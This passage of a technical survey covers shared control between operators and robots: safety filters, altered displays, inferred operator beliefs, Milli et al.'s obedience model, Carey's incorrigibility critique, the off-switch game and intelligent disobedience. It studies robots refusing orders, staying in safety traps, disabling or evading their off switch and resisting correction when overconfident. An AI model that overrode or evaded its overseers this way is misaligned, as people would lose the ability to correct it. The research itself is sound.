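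The software seems to wait too long if it interrupts the driver only when failure is more likely than not. If a needless takeover does a hundredth as much harm as a crash, and a timely one prevents the crash, the software should act when the chance of a crash reaches about 1%. With 15 samples, it could not measure a risk that small, since a single bad prediction counts as 7%. Fan and Kennedy found similar performance with thresholds between 40% and 60%. That range excludes the much earlier interventions that might have prevented these failures.

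A lower threshold would cause more false overrides, and the success rate would not reveal them. Fan and Kennedy counted a takeover as successful if the car stayed safe until the software had full control. A needless takeover from a competent driver would count as a success, while a crash in which the software never intervened would not affect the rate. They would need to compare all crashes with and without the system to find out whether it makes driving safer overall.

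### Safety limits that move

A filter can also fail because its limits move. For example, a speed limiter might let a car go up to 10% faster than it was going a minute earlier. A car that starts at 50 mph and always drives at the limit would reach 97 mph after seven minutes without breaking the rule.

Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, found a similar problem in their earlier design. Their filter restrains the automation, not the pilot. It limits how much the automation may add to the pilot's commands by keeping the pilot's workload within an acceptable range. They calculate workload from how far and how fast the pilot moves the controls. The earlier version set that range from the aircraft's actual motion, which the automation had already influenced. When they simulated a fault that made the assistance drift steadily, the range drifted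 too, and the filter kept letting the faulty commands through.

Their solution is to simulate what the aircraft would do if the pilot flew alone and calculate the limits from that. The filter also keeps the real aircraft close to the simulated one. They tested the new version on a computer model of an F-16 with a mathematical model of a pilot, making the automation's output drift, freeze, reverse or become 35 times too strong. Without the filter, these faults made the error in following the intended pitch angle 8% to 77% larger than when the pilot flew alone. With it, the error was at most about 11% larger.

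When the automation worked properly, unrestricted assistance reduced the pilot's error by 30%, but assistance limited by the protective filter reduced it by only 13%.

This design suits cases where the machine is faulty and the pilot is competent. If the pilot is disoriented, a simulation of the pilot flying alone includes the disorientation, and the filter will keep the aircraft close to the path the pilot would mistakenly fly. A filter meant to correct people needs limits, such as the height of the ground, that don't depend on the recent behaviour of either the pilot or the machine.

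### Changing what the operator sees

An operator who is wrong about the situation may need better information more than better controls. In *Assisted Perception*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020) proposed a method called assistive state estimation, which alters what the operator sees so that the operator's belief about the situation matches the machine's estimate. The operator still chooses every action, and the software doesn't need information about the operator's goal while it is helping.

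The software first works out its own state estimate from the sensors. It then uses a model of the operator to predict what they would believe after seeing each possible display, and picks the one that brings their belief closest to its own:

display = the option that minimises D(machine's belief ‖ operator's predicted belief)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities matches another and is zero when they are identical. Suppose the forklift's software estimates a 95% chance that a worker is behind the pallets. It predicts that the operator will estimate the chance as 5% after seeing the plain video, but 90% if the display adds an outline of a crouching person. The divergence is about 2.65 for the plain video and 0.02 with the outline, so the software adds the outline.

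The difficult part is modelling how a particular person forms beliefs. Reddy and colleagues asked people after each attempt what they had been trying to do, and calculated what someone with an accurate picture would have done. They then looked for the mistaken beliefs that best explained the person's choices. For example, a player who lands a spacecraft at a bad angle but otherwise handles it sensibly may be underestimating its tilt.

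Twelve people each tried four computer tasks. In two of the tasks, the researchers knew in advance what made the person's picture inaccurate, and in the other two the software had to learn it.

| Task | Problem with the person's picture | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying handwritten digits | Only a little of the image visible at a time | Revealed the most informative parts first |
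| Driving game | Delayed picture | Predicted and showed the current scene |
| Finding a way through a simulated space | Limited view, and memory of only some landmarks | Pointed out useful landmarks nearby |
| Landing a spacecraft in a game | Limited view, and probably underestimated tilt | Exaggerated the tilt indicator |

Performance improved substantially on all four tasks compared with an unaltered display. The driving result is the most relevant to remote operators. The same method could display a forklift at its current position instead of where it was half a second ago. But the software can only predict from information it already has, so it cannot show a worker who stepped into the aisle after the camera captured the latest image received.

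In the spacecraft experiment, the display improved performance by showing a false value, which could be dangerous outside a game. A remote operator who learned to read tilt accurately, or a colleague with better judgement who took over the controls, would see an exaggerated tilt and correct too much. Reddy and colleagues assumed that people would not change how they interpret the display, although they report that in practice such changes tended to help. The result is early, based on 12 people playing short games, and does not show how a trained operator would react to an altered instrument over months of work.

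### Showing what the software has inferred

Later experiments have given the operator the software's information in other ways. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the robot's movement to show which goal it had inferred. If a cup and a box of tissues lie in nearly the same direction, an arm that takes the shortest path could be heading for either. The software instead chooses a slightly exaggerated path that would make little sense if the arm were reaching for the other object.

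Twenty people tried this in a simulation with two goals close together. Halfway through each attempt, the simulation paused and they were asked which goal the software had inferred. They were correct 54% of the time when the software took the shortest path, barely better than guessing, and 96% to 99% of the time when it exaggerated the movement. In a second test, 15 people controlled a real robot arm with 27% less effort than before, but each attempt took 12% longer.

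People who can see that the software has guessed wrong can correct it sooner, if it lets them. In this system, the operator's share of a blended command falls from 60% to as little as 20% as the software becomes more confident and the arm gets closer to the goal. The arm's maximum speed is 5 centimetres a second. If the software is almost certain about the wrong object and the operator pushes as hard as possible in the opposite direction, the arm still moves towards the wrong object at 3 centimetres a second. Continued pushing should lower the software's confidence and give the operator more control, but this takes time. Liu and colleagues did not test confident wrong guesses, and acknowledge that their method could make such guesses harder to ignore.

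*Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses touch to warn operators of likely failure. The operator moves a pair of mechanical arms, and two robot arms copy them. Software trained on 500 recordings of successful and failed attempts estimates whether the current movement is likely to succeed. As the estimate falls, motors in the mechanical arms resist the movement and pull gently towards a better one. The researchers limited the force so the operator could still push through it.

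Operators attempted ten household tasks, such as folding a towel and scooping rice, 40 times each. They failed in 6 of the 400 attempts, compared with 40 when they used the best rival system, which let them feel contact forces but did not predict failure. The software had learned from recordings of the same ten tasks, however, so it may do less well on unfamiliar ones. It is also designed to give low scores to movements unlike those in its recordings. An operator who makes an unusual but correct movement, such as pulling the robot's arm away from a child's hand, could therefore feel resistance.

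### When the machine's estimate is wrong

The forklift example shows how differently these approaches handle the machine's mistakes. In one case, the scanner mistakes a strip of plastic film for a worker, and the operator correctly orders the forklift forward at 1 metre per second. In the other, the scanner misses a real worker visible to the operator on plain video. The planning software selects a speed of 1 metre per second, but an operator who sees the worker orders a stop.

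| Approach | Scanner detects a worker who is not there | Scanner misses a real worker |
|---|---|---|
| Equal blending | Forklift creeps forward at half a metre per second | Forklift drives at the worker at half a metre per second |
| Safety filter on the operator's commands | Forklift will not move | Operator's order to stop goes through |
| Resistance in the joystick | Operator can push through it | Operator can stop freely |
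| Altered picture | Operator sees a worker and wrongly waits | Operator may see an empty aisle and drive on |

A safety filter causes the most trouble when it raises a false alarm. When it misses a danger, an alert operator who has not come to rely on it is no worse off than without it. Limited resistance does less harm in both cases, but it would not stop a determined operator who was wrong.

An altered picture can do the most harm, because it can remove the operator's ability to notice the machine's mistake. In principle, the method can convey uncertainty. If the software estimates a 60% chance that a worker is present, the display is meant to make the operator 60% sure too. But in the more complex tasks, Reddy and colleagues gave every estimate the same fixed amount of uncertainty, so the display could not show when an estimate was less certain than usual.

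Suppose the scanner misses one worker in 100 and an operator watching plain video misses one in 10. If their misses are unrelated and either can stop the forklift, both will miss about one worker in 1,000. Now suppose a display based only on the scanner replaces the video, and the operator always believes it. The operator now misses only one worker in 100, but these are the same workers the scanner misses, so the combined miss rate rises from about one in 1,000 to one in 100.

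If the forklift has no automatic brake, the altered picture is still a clear improvement, because it reduces the overall miss rate from one in 10 to one in 100. If the forklift can already stop itself, it would be safer to draw the scanner's detections over the live video. The operator could then still spot a worker the scanner had missed, though automation bias would probably make this less likely than before.

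## A model of obedience: when a robot does better by not following an order

Software that corrects an operator's command needs a basis for judging the command wrong. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied one such basis, the operator's earlier orders. They proved that a robot that learns what its operator wants from those orders can do better than one that follows every order. They also found that it can do worse if its model of the operator leaves something out.

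### Orders as evidence

In each round of the model, a person orders one action, and a robot carries out either that action or a different one. The robot's score measures how well the result suits the person. The person knows what they want, but the robot has to infer it from the orders.

Milli and colleagues describe each action by its features, such as how long a route takes or how much it shakes the load. The person's wants are a set of weights, one for each feature, and an action's value is the weighted sum of its features. The person sometimes orders the wrong action, and a number called β sets how often:

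P(order) ∝ exp(value of the ordered action / β)

The person nearly always orders the best action when β is close to zero, and orders almost at random when β is very large. Suppose a forklift can take a smooth route or a bumpy one, and the smooth one is worth 2 points more to the operator. The operator orders the smooth route 98% of the time if β is 0.5, 73% if it is 2 and 55% if it is 10.

Now suppose the forklift's software has the right values for β (2) and the difference in value, but starts with no information about which route the operator prefers. The operator orders the smooth route three times and then the bumpy one. Either they prefer the bumpy route and have made three mistakes, or they prefer the smooth one and have made one. The second explanation is about 7.4 times as likely, which gives an 88% chance that the operator prefers the smooth route. If the forklift ignores the fourth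 order and takes the smooth route, it has an 88% chance of gaining 2 points and a 12% chance of losing 2, for an average gain of about 1.5.

This works only if the operator wants the same thing every time, as Milli and colleagues assume. If the fourth load was unbreakable and the software could not represent that, the order for the bumpy route may have been right.

### Obedience and the autonomy advantage

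Milli and colleagues measure two things. Obedience, O, is the probability that the robot does what the person ordered. The autonomy advantage, Δ, is how much better the robot does on average than if it had followed the order:

Δ = average of (value of the robot's action − value of the ordered action)

When the robot obeys, the two values are the same and the round adds nothing to Δ, so any advantage must come from rounds in which it disobeys. A robot that always obeys has a Δ of zero, and its decisions are never better than its operator's. If a robot disobeys one order in ten and gains 1.5 points on average when it does, it has an O of 0.9 and a Δ of 0.15.

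The best possible robot considers every set of weights the person might have, assigns each a probability based on the orders so far, and picks the action with the highest expected value. It can always follow the order, so it disobeys only when another action has a higher expected value. If its probabilities are right, Δ cannot be negative.

This robot is fully obedient only if the person never errs. In that case, it can rule out every set of weights that would make any of the orders a mistake, so the latest order is the best action under all the weights that remain. If the person errs even occasionally, the robot eventually learns the weights well enough to recognise the mistakes and obey only the correct orders. If the person is right 99% of the time, O settles at 99%, and the robot's whole advantage comes from the one order in a hundred that it disobeys.

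### What the simulations found

Milli and colleagues simulated a person choosing among 10 actions with 10 features each, with β set to 2 and the weights and features drawn at random. Their robot chose whichever weights made the orders so far most probable, a simpler method than the best possible one. As the robot learned, Δ was positive and grew towards its maximum, while O fell. When people made more errors, the robot could eventually gain more, but it learned more slowly because their orders were poorer evidence.

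A rough calculation suggests that the simulated person gave the best of the ten orders only about half the time. A trained operator choosing between "go" and "wait" should do far better, so a robot would have much less to gain by disobeying.

The simpler method has two practical strengths. A robot using it obeys the person's first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best choice. It also makes the same decisions if its value for β is wrong, because the error multiplies all its estimated weights by the same factor and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. A wrong β can change the decisions of the theoretically best robot, because that robot balances the orders against its starting assumptions and β determines how much the orders count.

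### When the robot's model leaves something out

The result reversed when Milli and colleagues removed features from the robot's model. The robot obeyed less than it should have, and Δ could fall below zero, meaning a robot that simply obeyed would have done better. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. The robot was more obedient at first and still reached the maximum advantage eventually.

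Suppose the forklift's model includes travel time and damage to the load, but not how close it passes to people. At lunchtime the operator orders a route around the break area that takes a minute longer. In the model, this order can only be a mistake, so the forklift takes the short route and counts the minute saved as a gain of 1 point. If keeping away from people was worth 5 points to the operator, the real result is a net loss of 4 points.

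A robot with too simple a model may be unable to obey some orders. For example, its software might score each speed by multiplying it by a weight. If the weight is positive, full speed scores best, and if it is negative, stopping does. No weight makes half speed the best choice, so the robot never obeys an order to go at half speed, however often the operator repeats it. If the model also includes stopping distance, which grows with the square of speed, half speed is best under some weights. A richer model makes the robot more obedient because more of the orders can be the best choice under it.

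Milli and colleagues therefore first recommend giving the robot a richer model. They also suggest that the robot obey every order for an initial period while it tests its model. In their simulation this period lasted ten orders. For each one, the robot calculated whether it would have obeyed if that had been its first order. A robot with an adequate model should nearly always obey a first order. If the share of orders it would have obeyed fell below a set threshold, the robot kept obeying instead of relying on its own judgement.

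The robot that ran this check did better than the one without it when their models were missing features, and just as well when the models were complete. But the robot also follows any wrong orders among the first ten. That may be acceptable for choosing routes, but a forklift near people would still need a safety filter during those first ten orders.

### An error that the check misses

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replied that Δ is guaranteed to be non-negative only if the robot's model is right, and that the check catches only some kinds of wrong model. He described a robot whose software cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one. For example, a forklift's software might record "stop before the doorway" and "stop in the doorway" as the same action. The operator always orders the first, so the software predicts every order correctly and passes the check,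 but the forklift then begins to stop in the doorway.

Carey also worked out how much harm a simple programming error could do. In his example, a risky action is worth either 2 points or −50, depending on what the person wants, and a safe alternative is always worth 1. There is a 10% chance that the software has a plus sign where it should have a minus. With that error, the robot values the risky action at 2 or 54 points and chooses it whatever the person orders. Even if the person gives perfect orders, the average result is about −1 point. If the robot must always carry out an order to stop, the person can order the safe action, stop the robot if it starts the risky one, and average 0.9 points.

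The same criticism applies to the off-switch game, a related model of when a robot would let a person turn it off. Carey therefore wants the stop command to depend on a small, simple piece of software that engineers can verify separately. His proposal seems right for a machine that can stop safely, but he also showed that a badly designed robot might avoid situations where the stop command works.

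### Robots that notice the gap, or ask about it

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) later tested similar ideas on a real robot arm in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. People pushed the arm to correct how it carried a cup. The software estimated how well any set of weights could explain each push, and learned little from pushes that none could explain. Twelve people tried it on four tasks. When they corrected something missing from the model, the new method caused fewer unwanted changes to the rest of the arm's behaviour than the usual one. When the model included the feature they were correcting, the two methods did equally well.

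The software can still find a wrong explanation that fits people's movements. In another test, people guided the arm to keep the cup away from their bodies, a goal the model did not include. Some of their movements also kept the cup away from a laptop, which was a goal in the model, and the software inferred with high confidence that they were protecting the laptop. An arm that learned this might stop avoiding the person once someone moved the laptop.

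A robot can also ask people about what they want. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot compares several demonstrations of the same task. If people always hold a cup upright but move it past a laptop at widely varying distances, they may not care how close the cup comes to the laptop, or they may not have been thinking about it. The robot says it is uncertain about the laptop and asks people to keep it in mind while giving more demonstrations. The robot learned what people wanted more accurately this way than by asking about randomly chosen features of the task. But it chooses its questions from a list of possible features, so it cannot ask about a feature that isn't on the list.

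### Errors that are not random

In Milli and colleagues' model, the person sees the true situation but makes random errors. A forklift operator whose camera cannot show a crouching worker will instead give the same wrong order every time the worker is there, and the repetition makes the order look deliberate.

Treating a person's systematic errors as random can lead a robot to misjudge what the person wants. In simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), using the wrong model of a person's errors harmed the robot's inferences much more than the errors themselves did. One simulated person could plan only a few steps ahead and headed for the only reward within that range. Software that assumed random error would infer that this reward was nearly as good as a more distant one, or better, when the person had not taken the distant one into account.

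Theoretical results are less discouraging. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, showed that under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in a robot's estimate of what a person wants grows only in proportion to the error in its model of that person. Tiny biases can still make the estimate arbitrarily wrong if someone designs them to mislead. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that assuming a person makes random errors is safer than assuming the person is perfect, because the first assumption can be wrong in several ways without misleading the robot. A robot can therefore tolerate misjudging how often its operator errs at random, but misjudging why the operator errs is more dangerous.

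### Inferring what the person believes

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes software that infers a person's wants and beliefs together. In one example, a man takes a long route through a small town, passes a noodle shop that is closed, and eats at a vegetarian café. He may have gone the long way to avoid a tempting doughnut shop, or because he wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. His route is evidence that he likes noodles if he thought the noodle shop was open, but it isn't evidence either way if he knew it was closed.

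The 40 people whom Evans and colleagues asked to explain the route cited false beliefs or simple preferences more often than temptation. The software and the people ranked the same three kinds of explanation as most likely, but neither could identify the right one from a single walk. Similarly, an operator who sends a forklift towards a hidden worker may believe the aisle is empty or may not care about the worker. A robot can tell these explanations apart by observing what the operator does when a worker is in plain view.

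In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) studied false beliefs about how a machine moves. They assumed that people act sensibly given what they believe, and looked for the beliefs that would make people's actions sensible. Twelve people played a spacecraft-landing game, and most attempts without help failed. The players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did, which made them underestimate the effect of gravity.

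At each key press, the software used this mistaken belief to calculate where the player expected the spacecraft to go, then fired whichever engines would take it there. Players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less. Although the software was replacing their commands, their agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

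The software first had to learn from attempts in which it was told where the player was trying to land. Reddy and colleagues found that learning people's goals and beliefs at the same time was usually too difficult. This is a serious obstacle for a robot that receives an unexpected order, because it may know neither the operator's goal nor the operator's beliefs.

In their later work on altered displays, Reddy and colleagues applied the same idea to beliefs about the current situation. The probability of an order depends on what the operator would do in each possible situation and on how likely the operator is to believe they are in it:

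P(order) = sum over situations of P(order | situation) × P(operator believes in that situation)

### "Go" when there may be a pedestrian

Suppose a delivery robot has stopped at a crossing and its remote operator tells it to go. When a pedestrian is there, the operator misses them 10% of the time. The operator says "go" 95% of the time if they see nobody, and 1% of the time if they see someone, perhaps by pressing the wrong button. For simplicity, assume the operator never sees a pedestrian who is not there.

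In 1,000 cases with a pedestrian present, the operator misses the pedestrian in 100 and says "go" in 95 of those. The operator sees the pedestrian in the other 900 and says "go" in 9. Of these 104 orders to go, 95 (91%) come from an operator who has missed the pedestrian. If the robot is certain the pedestrian is there, it should conclude that the operator has probably not seen them, and stay where it is.

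A robot that is less certain also has to consider that the operator may be right. In 1,000 cases without a pedestrian, the operator says "go" 950 times. If the robot's sensors gave a 50% chance of a pedestrian before the order, the new estimate is

104 / (104 + 950) ≈ 10%

The order is therefore useful evidence, but a 10% chance of hitting someone is still far too high. Suppose that going always causes a collision if the pedestrian is there, and that a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop. On average, going is then as bad as about 99 needless stops, while staying is as bad as 0.9 of one.

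| Robot's estimate before the order | Estimate after "go" | Staying is better if a collision is worse than a needless stop by more than |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 0.1 times |
| 90% | 50% | 1 time |
| 50% | 10% | 9 times |
| 10% | 1.2% | 82 times |
| 1% | 0.1% | About 900 times |

The last row shows that a robot that stays put in such cases will make about 900 needless stops for each collision it prevents. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful the stops are.

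With the same numbers, a robot that assumes its operator sees everything would expect "go" 1% of the time when a pedestrian is present, but would receive it 10.4% of the time. Using the formula from Milli and colleagues with a fixed β, it would infer that the operator cares less than half as much about avoiding pedestrians as they do. It might later drive too close to people even when nobody had ordered it to.

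### What the operator could have seen

The 10% miss rate matters as much as the robot's own certainty. If poor light or a parked van makes the operator miss 90% of pedestrians at this crossing, "go" lowers the robot's estimate only from 50% to 47%. If the camera cannot show the pedestrian, the estimate should stay at 50%. A robot that still used the 10% miss rate would give the order far too much weight. The same problem arises with the remote assistant's wrong answer in Austin, because investigators have not described what was on the screen.

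Asking the operator again has the same weakness as asking two assistants who see the same video. Another "go" would lower the estimate from 10% to 1.2% if the second look were independent of the first, but would leave it at 10% if the van still hid the pedestrian.

Robots are beginning to estimate what a person has and has not seen. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) simulated a person returning to a house where most of the objects had moved. A robot followed the person and used their position and the direction they faced to infer where they believed each object was. Its estimates were off by an average of about 0.36 metres per object. But the simulated person noticed everything in view, which no real operator does. A robot with a remote operator has a record of the video it sent, but not of what the operator noticed.

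A robot that detects a person's false belief must also decide whether to intervene. In *MindHelper* (2026), a household robot stays silent until the false belief stops the person from completing a task, such as finding an apple that is now in the refrigerator. This avoids pestering people, but it is the wrong trigger for a delivery robot, because an operator who hasn't noticed a pedestrian can still complete the task, and the robot would stay silent while the pedestrian was in danger.

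Hornig and Mirsky (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, offer a better trigger for that case, modelled on guide dogs. In their game, the person proposes actions, and the robot can only obey or veto them. The person can recognise an action that leads straight to the goal, but only the robot can tell which of the other actions are harmful. The robot's best strategy is to veto harmful actions and obey all others, which requires no information about the goal. The two will reach the goal if there is a safe way to it.

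If there is no safe way, the robot can keep blocking harmful orders indefinitely, which Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap. They assume that the robot can always identify harmful actions, but acknowledge that real robots make mistakes. The forklift that mistook plastic film for a worker, for example, could block every order to enter the aisle. Repeating the order would not help if the software had already discounted the operator's view, so someone would have to give it new evidence, for instance by pulling the film down.

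## Models of deference when person and robot know different things

In Milli and colleagues' model of obedience, the robot only has to learn what the operator wants. In practice, the robot and the operator often each have information that the other lacks. A forklift's scanner may detect a hidden worker, while the operator may have just heard from a colleague that the floor ahead is wet. If the robot then defers, letting the operator decide although it could act on its own judgement, the result can be worse even if both want the same thing and neither reasons badly.

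### The off-switch game

The simplest model of deference concerns a robot that a person can switch off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) gave the robot three choices about a planned action. It can go ahead without asking, for instance by disabling its off switch, propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off. The robot's only aim is to get the best result for the person. The person knows what the action is worth, but the robot has only an estimate. Switching off is worth 0.

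Suppose a forklift's software finds a faster way to stack pallets. There is an 80% chance that the plan suits the operator and is worth 10 points, and a 20% chance that it is worth −20 because it blocks something the operator needs. Going ahead without asking is worth 4 points on average. If the forklift waits and the operator always decides correctly, the operator allows the good plan and stops the bad one, for an average of 8. In general,

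gain from waiting = average value when the person decides − the better of (average value of acting, 0)

Here the gain is 4 points, the loss that the operator prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the gain is never negative if the person always decides correctly. A robot that is 99% sure of its plan still has a small reason to wait, because the person will switch it off only if the plan is bad.

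The result depends on the robot treating the person's decision as information. If its software modelled the off switch as triggering at random, waiting would never improve on the better of the other two choices.

### A person who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's task is clear and the child is unlikely to know when to press it.

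They model a person's mistakes with a number β, much as Milli and colleagues do. The chance that the person allows an action worth U is

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

In the pallet example, the gain from waiting shrinks as β rises and eventually becomes a loss.

| β | Operator allows the good plan | Operator allows the bad plan | Average value of waiting | Gain over acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 8.0 | 4.0 |
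| 5 | 88% | 2% | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 73% | 12% | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 62% | 27% | 3.9 | −0.1 |
| Very large | 50% | 50% | 2.0 | −2.0 |

If the robot's estimate follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain is

σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here *s* is the average rate at which the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and *c* is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. σ²*s* is the benefit of the person's knowledge, and |μ|*c* is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it equally often but at random.

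This model assumes that the operator's worst mistakes are the rarest, which is often untrue when something blocks the camera's view. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) removes this restriction by letting the chance of a mistake take any value, with one value for good actions and another for bad ones. Suppose the operator allows 95% of good plans but also 90% of bad ones. Waiting is then worth 7.6 − 3.6 = 4 points, the same as not asking.

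The more reliable the robot, the more accurate the operator has to be to be worth deferring to. If the operator is equally accurate about good and bad plans, the forklift that is 80% sure of its plan should wait, provided the operator is right more than two-thirds of the time. If the forklift were 99% sure, the operator would have to be right more than 98% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that designers can make a robot defer more by making it less sure than its evidence justifies, but that this produces worse results, especially when the robot has more actions to choose from.

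### When each has private information

In the off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its main example, a person wants a software assistant to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has code that works on one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

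| Person's version | Legacy code (made for 1.0) | Modern code (made for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for permission. With version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses. With version 2.0, it is worth +2 on average, so the person agrees. The four results are 0, 0, −1 and +5, which average 1.

If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits for permission only when it has modern code, the results are +3, −1, 0 and +5, an average of 7/4. The average improves because legacy code now runs on version 1.0. The person had been blocking it there in case it was modern code, which would crash the computer. A perfectly rational person who shares the assistant's goal therefore does better if the assistant sometimes acts without permission.

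The person and the assistant would do better still if the assistant could send a short message saying which code it had. The person could then decide correctly in all four cases, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always wait. Garber and colleagues proved more generally that a party who knows everything the other knows can make every decision without loss, even if neither knows the whole situation. So if one party can pass on everything it has observed, the other can take charge.

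Garber and colleagues constructed a case in which the robot defers less as the person learns more. There are now three equally likely versions of the operating system and two types of code.

| Person's version | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask before running code. The person refuses whenever the digit is 1, which prevents the loss of 2 from running type A code on version 1.1. If the person can see the full number, they will agree on version 1.1 because the possible gain of 3 outweighs the possible loss of 2. Asking about type A code then no longer prevents that loss, and it gives up the gain of 1 on version 1.0, where the person still refuses. The assistant should therefore run type A code without asking. Letting the person see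 the full number raises the average result from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant defers less.

Giving the assistant less information, or letting it send a few more messages, can also make it defer less. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. For designers, how often a robot asks for permission is a poor measure of how well it and its operator work together.

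A robot's request for permission also gives the person information. In the file-deletion example, a person who receives a request can infer that the code is modern. Many people do not make such inferences, and Garber and colleagues show that giving more information to a person who ignores what the request implies can make the joint result worse. Waymo's cars sometimes request help even when they could confidently proceed, so the company's assistants can infer less from a request than the person in the model can.

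All of these results assume that both parties want the same thing, that they make a single decision, that asking has no penalty and that the person reasons perfectly from what they have seen. For a robot, asking usually has a penalty. In the file-deletion example, telling the person everything and always waiting is best only if each question lowers the payoff by less than half a point. If the penalty is larger, the assistant does better by running legacy code without asking.

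### What a guide dog does

Trainers teach guide dogs to act on information that their handlers lack. If a blind handler says "forward" and a car is coming, the dog stays where it is. The handler knows where they want to go, and the dog can see the traffic. Researchers call this intelligent disobedience, which means refusing an order because it would lead to harm that the person giving it has not seen. A guide dog may also pull its handler around an obstacle, which is closer to taking over than to vetoing an order.

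Reuth Mirsky and Peter Stone proposed five steps by which a robot could do the same. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) applied them to a resident named Mohammed, who has breathing problems and depression and asks a robot to fetch his bag to help him relax.

1. The robot starts from standing goals, such as keeping residents healthy.
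2. It works out the immediate goal, which is to relax.
3. It infers how Mohammed plans to reach that goal. He has turned down chewing gum that is closer and insists on the bag, so the robot infers that he wants the cigarettes that may be in it.
4. It checks the plan against the goals and finds that smoking would harm his health.
5. It looks for a way to resolve the conflict, for example by explaining that the home forbids smoking and offering meditation or a talk with a nurse.

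Paster and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses. Mohammed may value a cigarette above his health, and the bag may contain a phone he wants to use to relax. Unlike the guide dog, which sees the car, the robot has seen no cigarettes. If the bag holds a phone, the robot would be refusing a harmless request because its state estimate is wrong, and an explanation about smoking would puzzle Mohammed. The robot could ask what he wanted from the bag, which would take a few seconds.

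### How a safety trap arises

In Hornig and Mirsky's game of orders and vetoes, the person scores 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for coming to harm. The robot scores 1 each time it blocks a harmful order, and −1 each time it blocks a harmless one or allows a harmful one.

A safety trap is a set of situations in which no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another situation in the set. Suppose a guide robot and its blind user come to a fork on their way to a café. One path leads to the café, and the other goes through a one-way gate into a yard whose only exit crosses a fast road. Walking through the gate is harmless, so the robot allows it. Once they are inside, the user can walk around the yard, but the robot vetoes every attempt to cross the road, so the user stays safe but never reaches the café.

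The scoring makes this worse because the robot earns a point every time the user tries to cross the road but nothing for arriving at the café, so it would score more in the yard. Hornig and Mirsky argue that the user can prevent this by repeatedly proposing the action that reaches the goal, since the robot then loses a point for each refusal. That works at the café door, but at the fork neither path reaches the goal in one step, and the user may not know which one leads to the yard. If the robot got no points for a justified veto and only a penalty for allowing harm, it would no longer score more in the yard.

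The robot also needs to look further ahead. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) describes a guide robot that could safely take the next turn but recognises that the route leads to a crossing its user cannot manage, so it immediately proposes a different route. Doing the same at the fork would keep the user out of the yard.

Hornig and Mirsky assume that the robot recognises every hazard and that hazards never move. A robot that sometimes reports hazards that are not there can leave the pair stuck on a safe route. If a trip takes ten steps and the robot persistently blocks 2% of harmless steps, about 18% of trips will get stuck. Hornig and Mirsky conclude that the person can trust the robot to prevent harm, but a user who does so may stop listening for traffic and fail to notice a car that the robot has missed.

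### The robot may be the one in error

The main objection to intelligent disobedience is that a robot allowed to refuse orders is harder to correct when it is wrong. Such a robot refuses an order that conflicts with its own estimate of the situation, and that estimate will sometimes be wrong. The software may not detect the error, in which case the robot refuses as firmly as when it is right. If the person can correct the robot only by giving orders, which it may also refuse, the error continues.

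When a robot refuses, it relies by definition on its own estimates, and the 737 MAX shows how badly wrong a machine's estimate can be. The software sometimes has no sign of its error, but many robots can register uncertainty, and the off-switch game explains why an uncertain robot would accept correction. However, a robot may not register uncertainty when it most needs to, as in the sudden sideways movements of Avride's cars, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident robot will be difficult to correct.

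The off-switch game therefore offers limited reassurance. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the game's result weakens if the person is irrational or the robot is overconfident. Carey's example of a programming error shows that a robot with a wrong model may ignore even perfect orders. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, use that source and then decide for itself.

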